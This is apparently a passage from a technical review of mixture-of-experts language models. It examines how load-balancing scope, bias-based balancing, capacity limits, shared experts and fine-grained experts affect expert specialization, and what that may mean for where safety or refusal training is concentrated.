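Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, of which 0.6, 2.5 and 6.6 billion were active per token. The smallest model had 64 experts per layer and the others had 160. Each model used 4 routed experts and 4 shared experts per token. The main comparisons changed only the number of sequences used to measure expert use in the load-balancing loss.

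They measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Perplexity with narrow scope | Perplexity with wide scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 8.167 (4 sequences) | 8.038 (512 sequences) |
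| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 7.383 (2 sequences) | 7.198 (512 sequences) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 5.778 (16 sequences) | 5.603 (512 sequences) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 5.862 (8 sequences) | 5.779 (128 sequences plus buffer) |

In the smallest model, perplexity fell steadily as the scope widened from 2 to 512 sequences, and most of the gain came by 128. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than running 6 experts per token instead of 4, which takes 50% more expert computation.

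The researchers then counted how often each expert ran on code, math and English literature. With micro-batch balancing, almost all experts ran equally often on literature. A few ran somewhat more often on code and math, but none ran on more than 15% of the tokens in any domain. With global-batch balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the math tokens. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would run on about 6% of them in a layer with 64 experts and 2.5% in one with 160. Many of the same experts also ran often on all three kinds of Chinese text, and they hardly overlapped with the experts that ran often on code. Fewer experts ran especially often on general English text.

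A wider scope also makes the expert counts less noisy, because they include more tokens. To separate this from the effect of diversity, Qiu and colleagues computed the counts from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. In the 120-billion-token run, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167). The longer run gave a similar result. Diversity therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in perplexity. It probably explains the specialization too, but the researchers didn't report expert frequencies for this control.

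Weakening the micro-batch loss did not lower perplexity as much as balancing over a wider scope. Reducing the loss weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only to 8.154, and reducing it to 0.001 gave 8.159.

The timing of the change also mattered. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching from balancing over 2 sequences to balancing over 512 after 10,000 steps achieved a little over half of the improvement from using the wide scope throughout, and switching halfway achieved a third. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing settling early, which OLMoE's developers also observed. Switching from 512 to 2 at the halfway point lost about 95% of the improvement. So a wide scope in pretraining may not protect a model's routing if a later training stage balances over a few sequences.

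These controlled experiments are good evidence that scope affects specialization by domain. They don't establish that specialization improved the models' predictions, since changing the scope could have caused both. The only evidence of specialization is how often each expert was selected. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialization more rigorously, and they did not study fine-tuning.

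Results from other models only partly fit this account. *ST-MoE* balanced load over a narrow scope and found no language experts, which is consistent with it. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that OpenMoE, whose routing mostly followed token identity, used micro-batch balancing, and that Qwen3 uses a global-batch loss. But OLMoE has experts that clearly specialize in arXiv papers, and it also used micro-batch balancing, according to *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026). A narrow balancing scope therefore weakens specialization by domain but doesn't always eliminate it.

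A wide balancing scope doesn't guarantee such specialization either. For EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min had the router choose a pool of experts for each document and restricted the document's tokens to that pool. Micro-batch balancing worked against the pools and made training unstable, so they switched to global balancing. When they kept only the 12.5% of experts most relevant to each subject, the finished model lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on subject tests. An otherwise identical model without the pools, which also appears to have used global balancing, lost about 15 points, and its experts mostly specialized in things like prepositions and punctuation.

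### Balancing without a loss

A balancing loss changes the router's weights for a purpose other than predicting text. To avoid this, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a bias, bᵢ, that affects only whether the router selects it. The router picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the ordinary routing score, but it weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, the biases change by the rule

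bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens expert i processed, c̄ is the average over all experts, and u is a small step, 0.001 in the main experiments. The bias falls by u for an overused expert and rises by u for an underused one.

The biases first move tokens that score almost as high for an underused expert as for an overused one. For example, suppose the router picks one expert per token, and a token scores 0.60 for expert 1, which is overused, and 0.58 for expert 2, which is underused. If the biases close the gap by 0.002 per batch, the token goes to expert 2 after 11 batches. A token with scores of 0.90 and 0.30 would still go to expert 1 at that point.

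Wang, Gao and colleagues compared this method with a balancing loss in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, perplexity was 9.50 with biases and 9.56 with the loss. On average across layers, the busiest expert exceeded an equal share of the load by 4% with biases and 72% with the loss. The larger model gave similar results.

However, their balancing loss applied to each sequence and their biases to each batch, so the comparison changed both the method and the scope. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) separates the two by also testing a balancing loss on each batch. In models with 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss on each sequence, and 2.253 with either biases or a balancing loss on each batch. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so the biases' advantage in these tests seems to have come from their wider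 scope.

Qiu and colleagues confirmed that the bias method also needs a wide scope. In their smallest model, it gave a perplexity of 8.521 when the counts came from 4 sequences and 8.080 when they came from 512. The balancing loss did better at both scopes, with 8.167 and 8.038. The update rule suggests why scope matters. In the example with code and prose experts, a micro-batch of code would lower the biases of experts 1 and 2, and a micro-batch of prose would raise them again. The biases would change with the subject of the latest micro-batch, even though the experts were already used equally in the long run.

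Other results for loss-free balancing are mixed. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found that it did worse than a standard balancing loss on a set of seven benchmarks. They suggest that small batches may explain the result in their smaller model, but loss-free balancing also trailed by about 2 points in a 10.3-billion-parameter model, where they tuned it with a larger batch. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the imbalance within a batch increased sharply with the number of experts when the biases were used.

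The label "loss-free" can also be misleading, because DeepSeek-V3 combines the biases with a balancing loss on each sequence, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as a guard against extreme imbalance within a sequence. Grouping released models by whether they use a balancing loss can therefore misclassify a model.

### The direction that all tokens share

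Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical account of what balancing does to a router. They write the hidden state of token i as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is common to all tokens and the ξᵢ, which distinguish the tokens, average to zero. The router matrix P turns μ into one number per expert, which it adds to that expert's score for every token. If μ adds more to expert 1's score than to the others, all tokens lean toward expert 1.

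Their Proposition 2 uses a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split of 1/E among E experts. If the scores are small, the softmax of a score vector z is approximately

1/E + (z − z̄)/E

where z̄ is the mean of the scores. Averaging over tokens cancels the ξᵢ. If mₑ is what μ adds to expert e's score and m̄ is the mean of these additions, then

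loss ≈ (1/E²) Σₑ (mₑ − m̄)²

The loss is close to zero only if μ adds about the same amount to every expert's score. Equal additions don't change which scores are highest, so μ barely influences the choice of experts, which depends instead on what distinguishes the tokens. The proof covers a router trained only for balance. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the effect to be partial in a real model, which is also trained to predict text.

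They suggest that this might explain Qiu and colleagues' results, because the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next and keeps the router from finding the informative directions. The algebra also supports a more specific explanation. Suppose code has an average hidden state of μ + d and prose has μ − d. Balancing over an even mix of the two makes the router insensitive to μ, but d cancels out of the average and can still affect routing. Balancing over code and prose separately makes the router insensitive to both μ + d and μ − d, and therefore to d, the direction that separates code from prose. If d instead separated harmful from harmless requests, balancing over each kind separately would remove the signal that routing concentration depends on.

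Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this on 16 passages of web text, comparing gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, and Trinity-Mini, which uses biases instead. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens grew more alike in later layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores didn't converge as much. The router responded less to the shared direction, as the proposition predicts. Trinity-Mini's router showed no sign of suppressing that direction.

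Other differences between the models could explain this result, including their architecture, training data and optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into changes in the weights. Gpt-oss-20b used AdamW, while Trinity-Mini used Muon. Trinity-Mini's hidden states also didn't grow more alike with depth, so its router may have had less to suppress. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which covers the Trinity models, describes a sequence-wise balancing loss alongside the biases. If Trinity-Mini used that loss, the comparison lacks a model trained without a balancing loss.

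A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, removes one of these problems because the two models have the same architecture. The suppression appeared in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which used a balancing loss, but not in Moonlight, which did not use one. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite used AdamW and Moonlight used Muon, so the optimizer still varies with the balancing method. The optimizer affected the hidden states, whose sizes ranged from about 25 to 35 in the layer that the researchers examined in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 12 to 14 in Moonlight.

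*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports controlled runs that better separate the two factors. Adding a balancing loss to the biases reduced the uneven push from the shared direction in all three optimizer set-ups and with every random seed, which supports Proposition 2. The optimizer also had a large effect. In the first MoE layer of the larger model, the busiest expert still received 2.2 to 2.8 times its fair share of tokens late in training with Muon, compared with 1.07 times with AdamW. Differences in routing between released models therefore can't be attributed to their balancing losses alone.

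### Does equal use amount to specialization?

A router that picked experts at random would use them all equally, and none would specialize. The router in the code-and-prose example also uses its experts equally, but they specialize completely by subject. Two fine-tuning studies tested how far balance and specialization can vary independently.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, look at specialization through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example would change the weights. If an expert receives examples with conflicting gradients, the changes partly cancel out. Their method, gradient-aligned routing, therefore rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients agree:

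reward = Σₖ ‖Gₖ‖² / dₖ

Here Gₖ is the sum of the gradients of the examples routed to expert k, and dₖ is the expert's load. Suppose three gradients have length 1, and the inner product, which measures agreement, is 0.9 for the first two and 0.2 for the other pairs. Grouping the first two together and leaving the third alone gives a reward of 2.9, while either of the other pairings gives 2.2. Dividing by the load prevents the reward from being high just because an expert receives many examples.

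The models were trained on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks and had eight experts, four of which ran per token. Specialization was measured by gradient purity, the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its dominant task. The table gives averages over two pretrained models whose original weights stayed fixed.

| Training method | Variance of expert load | Gradient purity | Accuracy |
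|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.031 | 0.437 | 75.9% |
| Balancing loss over each full update | 0.010 | 0.443 | 75.6% |
| Balancing loss within each micro-batch | 0.008 | 0.442 | 75.7% |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 0.015 | 0.565 | 77.0% |

The balancing losses reduced the variance in load by about two-thirds or more but left purity almost unchanged. Gradient-aligned routing halved the variance in load and raised purity. That increase is partly by design, since the method rewards something similar to purity, so it is less informative than the balancing losses' lack of effect on purity.

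Purity was also nearly the same under the two balancing losses. Each micro-batch in these experiments contained examples from a single task, a setting where Qiu and colleagues' results suggest the micro-batch loss might reduce purity. However, these runs provide little evidence about balancing throughout pretraining, because they were short, started from pretrained models and used small added experts, and the experts were not very specialized to begin with.

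In a separate test with top-1 routing, training on the task loss alone produced a single dominant expert in 17 of 25 runs. Gradient-aligned routing did so in only one run, so rewarding specialization can also prevent collapse.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, kept the balancing loss and added two others. An orthogonality loss penalizes overlap between the outputs of the experts that process the same token. It takes the part of one output that points along another and squares its length. If two outputs are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the overlap is 0.8² = 0.64; if they are at right angles, it is 0. A variance loss rewards the router for giving an expert very different scores on different tokens:

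variance loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

where sᵢⱼ is the score of expert j for token i, s̄ⱼ is that expert's average score and n is the number of experts.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-MoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight with low-rank adaptation in both the router and the experts, using 6,000 examples for each benchmark. Adding their losses to the balancing loss reduced their measure of overlap between experts by up to 45% and increased the variance of routing scores by more than 150%, while load balance stayed nearly the same as with the balancing loss alone. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 44.8% to 50.9%.

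These results support the claim that experts can become more distinct without becoming less balanced. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, in principle, tokens can be divided equally among experts even when the experts are strongly distinct.

Guo and colleagues also claim that the balancing loss by itself makes experts overlap more, but their reported results contradict this. The model with only the balancing loss had better-separated expert clusters and more varied routing scores than the model with no added losses. Their measures also don't show whether experts specialize by subject, because two experts could give orthogonal outputs on every token and still process the same mixture of code, prose and harmful requests.

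Equal use also doesn't make experts interchangeable. Teng, Li and Wen took a model trained with a balancing loss and replaced each token's chosen experts with ones from the middle of the router's ranking. The prediction loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25. A model can therefore balance its routing over a large body of text and still depend heavily on particular experts for particular tokens. If refusal were causally concentrated in a few experts, it would be one case of this dependence.

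## What do capacity limits and dropped tokens change?

A load-balancing loss penalizes uneven expert use but can't guarantee equal use in every batch, so some developers also set a hard limit on how many tokens an expert may process. If safety examples mostly go to the same few experts, this limit could prevent those experts from learning some of what they otherwise would.

### A fixed number of places

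The limit began as a concession to hardware. The usual way to run a layer's experts in parallel needs blocks of equal size, and the TPU chips that Google used for early MoE models need to know those sizes in advance. In the form given by *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), each expert has

capacity = capacity factor × (tokens × k / experts)

The part in parentheses is the number of tokens each expert would receive if the load were even and each token used k experts. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 1.25 × 128 = 160 places. If the router sends 400 similar tokens to expert 1, the layer drops 240 of them. The other seven experts have 1,120 places for the remaining 624 tokens, so at least 496 places stay empty.

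A dropped token's vector continues to the next layer through the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around it, and the model still uses that vector to predict the next token. But expert 1 never processes the token, so it gets no gradient from it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) includes code in which the load-balancing loss counts dropped tokens along with the rest. With top-1 routing, that loss is the only training signal the layer's router gets from the 240 dropped tokens, and it pushes the router to send fewer tokens to expert 1. When k is larger, a token can lose one of its experts and keep the others.

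Which tokens lose their places in an expert depends on the order in which the places are filled. Zoph and colleagues filled them from left to right, so later tokens were more likely to be dropped. They also tried keeping the tokens with the highest routing probabilities, which helped when places were scarce, lowering the prediction loss from 1.428 to 1.409 at a capacity factor of 0.75. But this works only in an encoder, which reads the whole text at once. In a decoder, whether a token keeps its place would depend on later tokens, and the model learns to use that information to predict what comes next. In a safety-training example, the refusal follows the request, so filling places from left to right would tend to drop more of the refusal than of the request.

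The composition of the batch also affects whether tokens are dropped. In Zoph and colleagues' models, tokens competed for places only with others in the same small group, and the loss balanced expert use within each group. If the 400 similar tokens were spread evenly over ten groups of 1,024 tokens, each group would have 40 of them, and expert 1 might have room for them all.

### What dropping cost in early models

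The best-known experiments on capacity factors date from 2021 and 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest. Fedus and colleagues trained models with 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer and one active expert per token. The prediction loss was 1.561 with a capacity factor of 1.0, 1.553 with 1.25 and 1.554 with 2.0. Extra capacity barely improved the loss and slowed training from 1,000 examples per second to 860. One likely reason for the small improvement is that the load-balancing loss already kept the share of dropped tokens typically below 1%.

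Zoph and colleagues found a steadier benefit in models with 32 experts and top-2 routing. Raising the training capacity factor from 0.75 to 1.0, 1.25 and 2.0 reduced the loss from 1.402 to 1.378, 1.369 and 1.360. All four models had a capacity factor of 2.0 when tested. The last reduction is about a tenth of the gain from tripling the size of a dense model. They used 1.25 for their largest model because 2.0 made each training step 14% slower.

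Dropping tokens did more harm in *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022), which used 64 experts and top-1 routing. With a capacity factor of 1, the MoE model's validation loss was 0.15 lower than the dense model's. Without any dropping, it was 0.26 lower. The harm presumably depends on how many tokens exceed the limit, which can be a large share when nothing else balances the load. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) trained a small model with 8 experts and no balancing loss. Averaged across layers, the busiest expert received 45.3% of the routed tokens. A capacity factor of 1.25 would allow it 15.6%, so the limit would drop about two-thirds of the tokens routed to that expert.

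Safety training usually happens during fine-tuning, when dropping tokens seems to do less damage. Zoph and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, at different capacity factors, with and without the load-balancing loss.

| Capacity factor in fine-tuning | Tokens dropped, with balancing loss | Score | Tokens dropped, without balancing loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
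| 0.75 | 10.6% | 86.5 | 15.6% | 85.7 |
| 1.25 | 0.3% | 86.7 | 2.9% | 85.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 85.8 | 0.4% | 85.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.0% | 86.4 | 0.0% | 86.4 |

The scores don't rise or fall with the share of dropped tokens. Zoph and colleagues suggest that dropping tokens may even act as regularization, which keeps the model from memorizing its training examples.

This is weak evidence about refusal. Only one in four feed-forward layers in the model had experts, so a dropped token was still processed by the model's other layers. OLMoE has experts in every layer. The drop rates are also averages over all tokens. If safety examples made up 2% of the tokens and the limit dropped 60% of those, the overall rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points.

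### Letting experts pick the tokens

Expert-choice routing assigns each expert the c tokens that score highest for it, instead of assigning each token its k highest-scoring experts. Setting c to tokens × k / experts keeps total computation the same as in top-k routing. Every expert processes exactly the same number of tokens, without a balancing loss.

With expert choice, each expert in the 1,024-token example would take 128 tokens. Expert 1 would take its 128 highest-scoring tokens, perhaps all from the 400 similar ones. The other 272 similar tokens would then run only on experts for which they ranked in the top 128. Some tokens might get several experts and others none, which has the same effect as being dropped. Expert choice therefore sets a tighter limit than a capacity factor of 1.25 on how much a single expert can learn from similar examples.

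Expert choice hasn't replaced top-k routing in models that write text one token at a time. Li says it fits generation poorly because an expert has to compare tokens across a batch before choosing. A model that is still writing doesn't have the later tokens to compare. Diffusion language models avoid this problem because they refine many positions of a text together. In other language models, letting each token choose its experts is still the most common setting in the literature, according to *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

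### Dropless training

A developer could avoid dropping tokens by giving every expert as many places as the busiest one needs, but this is wasteful. With a capacity factor of 2, which *Slicing and Dicing* describes as common, at least half of the places stay empty, and an expert can still overflow. Gale and colleagues cite models that would have needed a factor as high as 11 to avoid dropping tokens.

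Their solution lets each expert process a different number of tokens. The system sorts the tokens by expert, divides each expert's tokens into small blocks of fixed size, and computes only the blocks it needs. Experts with more tokens get more blocks, so the processor still works on regular pieces but no expert has a maximum load. Training ran up to 40% faster than with an earlier system that avoided dropping tokens by adding padding.

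Dropless training now appears to be the usual choice, though the evidence comes more from software than from reports on individual models. *MoEBlaze* (2026) describes capacity limits as earlier practice and dropless routing as the focus of more recent work. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that dropless mode is the default in NVIDIA's widely used training software. The software also offers capacity limits because they make memory use predictable while the router is still poorly trained.

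*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model used dropless routing. In short trial runs, capacity factors between 1.0 and 1.5 made no meaningful difference to quality. Early training steps took about 15% longer without a capacity limit than with a factor of 1.5, but the gap narrowed as the router learned to balance the load.

A model's balancing method doesn't show whether the model drops tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, keeps DeepSeek-V3's combination of biases and a balancing loss. The biases and the loss both reduce overflow, but a developer still has to decide what to do with any that remains.

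Some very large training runs still use hard limits. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) compared dropping excess assignments with sending them to similar experts that had spare capacity, using models with more than 250 billion parameters trained on domain-specific tasks. Dropping gave better results and used less computation. The proposed explanation is that redirected tokens can change an expert in ways that interfere with its specialization. Fedus and colleagues had also found no benefit from sending overflow to a token's second-choice expert, and they suspected a similar cause.

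### What a hard limit would do to safety data

None of these experiments measured refusal or where safety training changed the weights, so the consequences for safety are inferred from how capacity limits work.

Suppose a share s of the tokens in a group comes from safety examples, and the router sends all of them to the same k experts. The other tokens spread evenly over all E experts. With capacity factor C, those k experts overflow when

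s > (C − 1) k / (E − k)

For a capacity factor of 1.25 and a layer that runs 8 of 64 experts, the threshold is 3.6%. For Kimi K2's 8 of 384 experts, it would be 0.5%. Overflow would start at a higher percentage in practice, because refusals consist mostly of ordinary words, which makes real safety examples less uniform than the calculation assumes. Still, the calculation suggests that a limit matters more in safety fine-tuning, where such examples can fill much of a batch, than in pretraining, where they are rare. A limit can also matter in pretraining if it applies to small groups of tokens, because a single harmful document can make up a large part of a group.

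If a layer drops the tokens that exceed an expert's capacity, the experts that would have learned most from the safety data learn from only part of it. The dropped tokens still train the rest of the model, including experts in other layers that process them. If the layer redirects the excess tokens instead, other experts in that layer learn from them. Either way, the limit would probably make updates less concentrated in the experts the router first chose.

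The effect could be small, because the 160 tokens that expert 1 keeps resemble the 240 it loses and may move its weights in much the same direction. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, so an expert that receives 40% of its tokens may change much more than 40% as much as it would with all of them. The limit also doesn't determine causal concentration, since an expert might learn enough from a few hundred tokens for refusal to depend on it.

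Dropless training removes this mechanism. All 400 similar tokens can reach expert 1 and train it, so updates can concentrate more than they could under a tight limit, although a balancing loss may still send some of the tokens to other experts. Capacity limits may still matter for models whose developers used one at any stage, even if only at the start of pretraining. If routing generally settles as early as OLMoE's did, a brief early limit might influence which experts later receive the safety data.

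## What do shared experts and many small experts change?

Balancing losses and capacity limits affect which tokens reach an expert. Developers can also change the experts themselves, by making them smaller and more numerous or by exempting some from routing. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing both to make experts specialize more. Many open-weight models have since used one or both.

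### Splitting the experts

In a layer with 16 large experts, two of them active per token, each expert handles many kinds of text, so its weights mix unrelated knowledge. To reduce this mixing, Dai and colleagues split each expert into m smaller ones and run m times as many per token, which leaves the layer's size and computation unchanged. With m = 4, the layer has 64 quarter-size experts and runs 8 of them per token.

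A feed-forward network adds up the contributions of its hidden units. Four quarter-size experts that always run together with equal weights can therefore compute exactly what the original expert did. But the router can also combine the pieces in new ways, and there are far more possible combinations:

choosing 2 of 16: 120

choosing 8 of 64: 4,426,165,368

A token in a soap recipe might then use one small expert for chemistry, another for quantities and a third for instructions. In the original layer, the router would pick only two large experts, which together would have to cover all three.

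Splitting experts doesn't narrow the range of tokens that each one processes. If use is even, each expert runs on 12.5% of the tokens both before the split (2/16) and after it (8/64). After the split, each expert does a smaller part of the work on each token it processes.

*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) tests whether the extra combinations let a layer compute more. It trains small "student" MoE models to imitate a "teacher" with random weights and 16 experts, 8 of them active. Students with fewer than eight active experts failed to match it, even with up to 16 times as many total parameters. This supports the argument about combinations, though a random teacher may be harder to imitate than anything a language model needs to learn.

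### Exempting some experts from routing

Almost every token needs some knowledge of grammar, so with ordinary routing many experts may each learn their own copy of it. Dai and colleagues add shared experts to hold such common knowledge once. The layer's output becomes

y = Σ Sⱼ(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the first sum covers all the shared experts Sⱼ and the second covers the selected routed experts. To keep computation constant, the layer runs one fewer routed expert for each shared one. Their main test model had 1 shared expert and ran 7 of 63 routed experts.

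Load balancing makes it hard for a routed expert to take on this role, because it discourages any routed expert from running on most tokens. Shared experts are exempt because the balancing loss covers only routed experts. Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in experts that run often or always, but would prefer the model to learn which experts those are, which they note the balancing loss currently hinders.

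### DeepSeekMoE's ablations

Dai and colleagues compared models with 2 billion parameters, of which about 0.3 billion were active, after training on 100 billion tokens. The baseline followed GShard, an earlier design, and ran 2 of 16 experts per token. Its prediction loss on the Pile was 1.867, compared with 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE. The baseline needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. A model that ran the equivalent of all 16 full-size experts on every token did only slightly better, at 1.806.

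They also added the two ideas one at a time. Turning one of the baseline's 16 experts into a shared expert improved most benchmark scores, and splitting the experts into 32 and then 64 improved overall performance further. With 64 experts, the number of shared ones hardly affected the loss, which was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. But this series has no 64-expert model without a shared expert, so it can't show whether shared experts still help once the experts are small.

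Dai and colleagues ran three further tests of how the finished model used its experts. In the first, they disabled the router's top choices for each token and made it choose from the rest. Performance fell more in DeepSeekMoE than in the enlarged baseline, though both started with the same loss. The comparison is reasonably fair, because disabling a sixteenth of the experts would remove about half of those each model normally runs on a token. Dai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts are less redundant. But the disabled experts differ from token to token, so the test doesn't show that any fixed group of experts matters more than the others.

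In the second test, they disabled the shared expert and ran an additional routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83% increase in perplexity. The model clearly depended on its shared expert, but it had never trained without one. A model trained without a shared expert might have learned the same common knowledge in its routed experts.

The third test varied the number of active routed experts. With four instead of seven, DeepSeekMoE still predicted text about as well as the baseline. A new model trained with three active routed experts, and half the baseline's active expert parameters, did better than the baseline.

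All three tests measure prediction loss, so they are evidence about redundancy and efficiency. None of them measured whether particular experts handle particular subjects.

### Where OLMoE disagrees

Muennighoff and colleagues confirmed that smaller experts help, but with diminishing returns. They kept total and active parameters fixed and trained for about 130 billion tokens. Activating 4 of 32 experts instead of 1 of 8 improved scores on two benchmarks by around 10%. Moving to 8 of 64 added only 1–2%.

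OLMoE's result for shared experts contradicted DeepSeekMoE's. A model with one shared expert and 3 of 31 routed experts active did slightly worse than one with 4 of 32 routed experts active, so OLMoE does not use shared experts. The paper suggests that sharing an expert reduces flexibility too much, because the number of possible combinations falls from 35,960 to 4,495.

The loss of expert combinations can't be the whole explanation. Making one expert shared leaves k/N of the original combinations, where k is the number of active experts and N the total. This fraction is 4/32 in OLMoE's test and 2/16 in DeepSeekMoE's, so both tests removed seven-eighths of the combinations. Yet performance declined slightly in OLMoE's test and improved in DeepSeekMoE's.

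In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without two shared experts at four sizes, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and varied the number of active experts from 6 to 10. Shared experts helped when few experts were active, but the advantage shrank or disappeared as more were activated.

| Study | Without shared experts | With shared experts | Effect of sharing |
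|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 2 of 16 | 1 shared, 1 of 15 routed | Better on most benchmarks |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 4 of 32 | 1 shared, 3 of 31 routed | Slightly worse |
| Li and colleagues, 6 active | 6 of 66 or 130 | 2 shared, 4 of 64 or 128 routed | Better |
| Li and colleagues, 10 active | 10 of 66 or 130 | 2 shared, 8 of 64 or 128 routed | Little or no benefit, sometimes worse |

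The last two rows are further evidence against the lost-combinations explanation. With 66 experts, making two of them shared leaves 0.7% of the possible combinations when 6 experts are active and 2.1% when 10 are. Sharing helped in the 6-expert case, where it removed more combinations.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to how the router learns. Training can discover better combinations of experts only if different choices produce noticeably different outputs. In their models, the shared experts dominated the layer's output, so changing the routed experts made little difference. When the researchers sampled routed experts from the router's own probabilities, the output varied about a tenth as much as in models without shared experts. Activating more experts creates more combinations to explore, which makes this weak learning signal a bigger problem.

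Li and colleagues also replaced the trained router with uniformly random choices, one layer at a time. In early and middle layers, this harmed models with shared experts much less than models without them. The harm grew steadily during training in models without shared experts, but hardly grew between 20% and 50% of training in models that had them. Li and colleagues infer that shared experts slow specialization, though Dai and colleagues designed them to do nearly the opposite.

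This account only partly explains the disagreement between DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE. It fits the direction of the disagreement, since DeepSeekMoE's test had two active experts and OLMoE's had four. But in Li and colleagues' models, sharing still helped with six active experts. The studies also used different data and training set-ups, and a difference in performance as slight as OLMoE's could depend on any of these factors.

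The harm may also be avoidable. Li and colleagues developed a training method that gives some of each token's active experts almost no weight early in training, so that the router has fewer useful combinations to explore. When trained this way, models with shared experts beat those without in every case they tested. The method made little difference to models without shared experts, which supports their diagnosis.

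### Do smaller experts specialize more?

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, varied the size and number of experts separately. They kept active parameters constant, so halving the size of each expert meant running twice as many. In the trained models, they set one expert's output to zero at a time and used the increase in prediction loss as a measure of specialization.

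Knocking out an expert did more damage in models with fewer experts, but the size of the experts made no difference. Arithmetic can explain much of this. With four active experts and even use, an expert runs on 25% of the tokens if there are 16 experts and on 3% if there are 128, so removing one affects far fewer tokens in the 128-expert layer. If the number of experts stays the same but each is half as large and twice as many are active, an expert runs on twice as many tokens and does about half as much on each. The damage from a knockout may therefore reflect an expert's workload as much as its specialization.

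DeepSeekMoE splits experts into more numerous, smaller ones, so Jha and colleagues' results imply that losing any single expert damages the model less. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding of less redundancy, because they removed every token's preferred experts, whereas Jha and colleagues removed one fixed expert that most tokens never used.

Repeating training data also made models more dependent on individual experts. Compared with training on all-new text, training on the same text 32 times increased the typical damage from knocking out an expert by a factor of 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and 2.3 in one with 128. If fine-tuning has the same effect, a small set of safety examples repeated many times could create more causal concentration than a large, varied set, especially in models with many experts.

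How much a model with small and shared experts specializes by subject also depends on how training balances load. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares two models of about 16 billion parameters, one trained with a balancing loss on each sequence and the other with biases adjusted after each batch. DeepSeek's researchers ran both on three domains from the Pile and divided each expert's load by the load it would have had if all experts were used equally. The model with biases specialized more across all layers.

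This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' results on balancing scope, but the evidence is less precise because the report shows the loads only in charts, without a summary statistic. The comparison also changes the balancing method and the scope at the same time. For the smaller models that vary them separately, DeepSeek's researchers report only prediction losses.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested how often the right answer was among Qwen1.5-MoE's ten most likely predictions with different sets of experts running. The rate was 3% with only the shared experts, zero with only the top routed expert, and 82% with both. Adding the other routed experts raised it only to 85%. OLMoE, which has no shared expert, typically needed three routed experts for comparable accuracy, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of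 sharing. Neither kind of expert was sufficient alone in Qwen1.5-MoE, so if refusal works like factual recall, it might depend on shared and routed experts together.

### What developers chose

Released models vary in both respects. The table also lists the share of tokens each routed expert would process if tokens were spread evenly, which is the number of active routed experts divided by the total number of routed experts. The counts for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b come from Li's survey.

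| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active routed experts | Even share of tokens | Shared experts | Load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 | Weak balancing loss |
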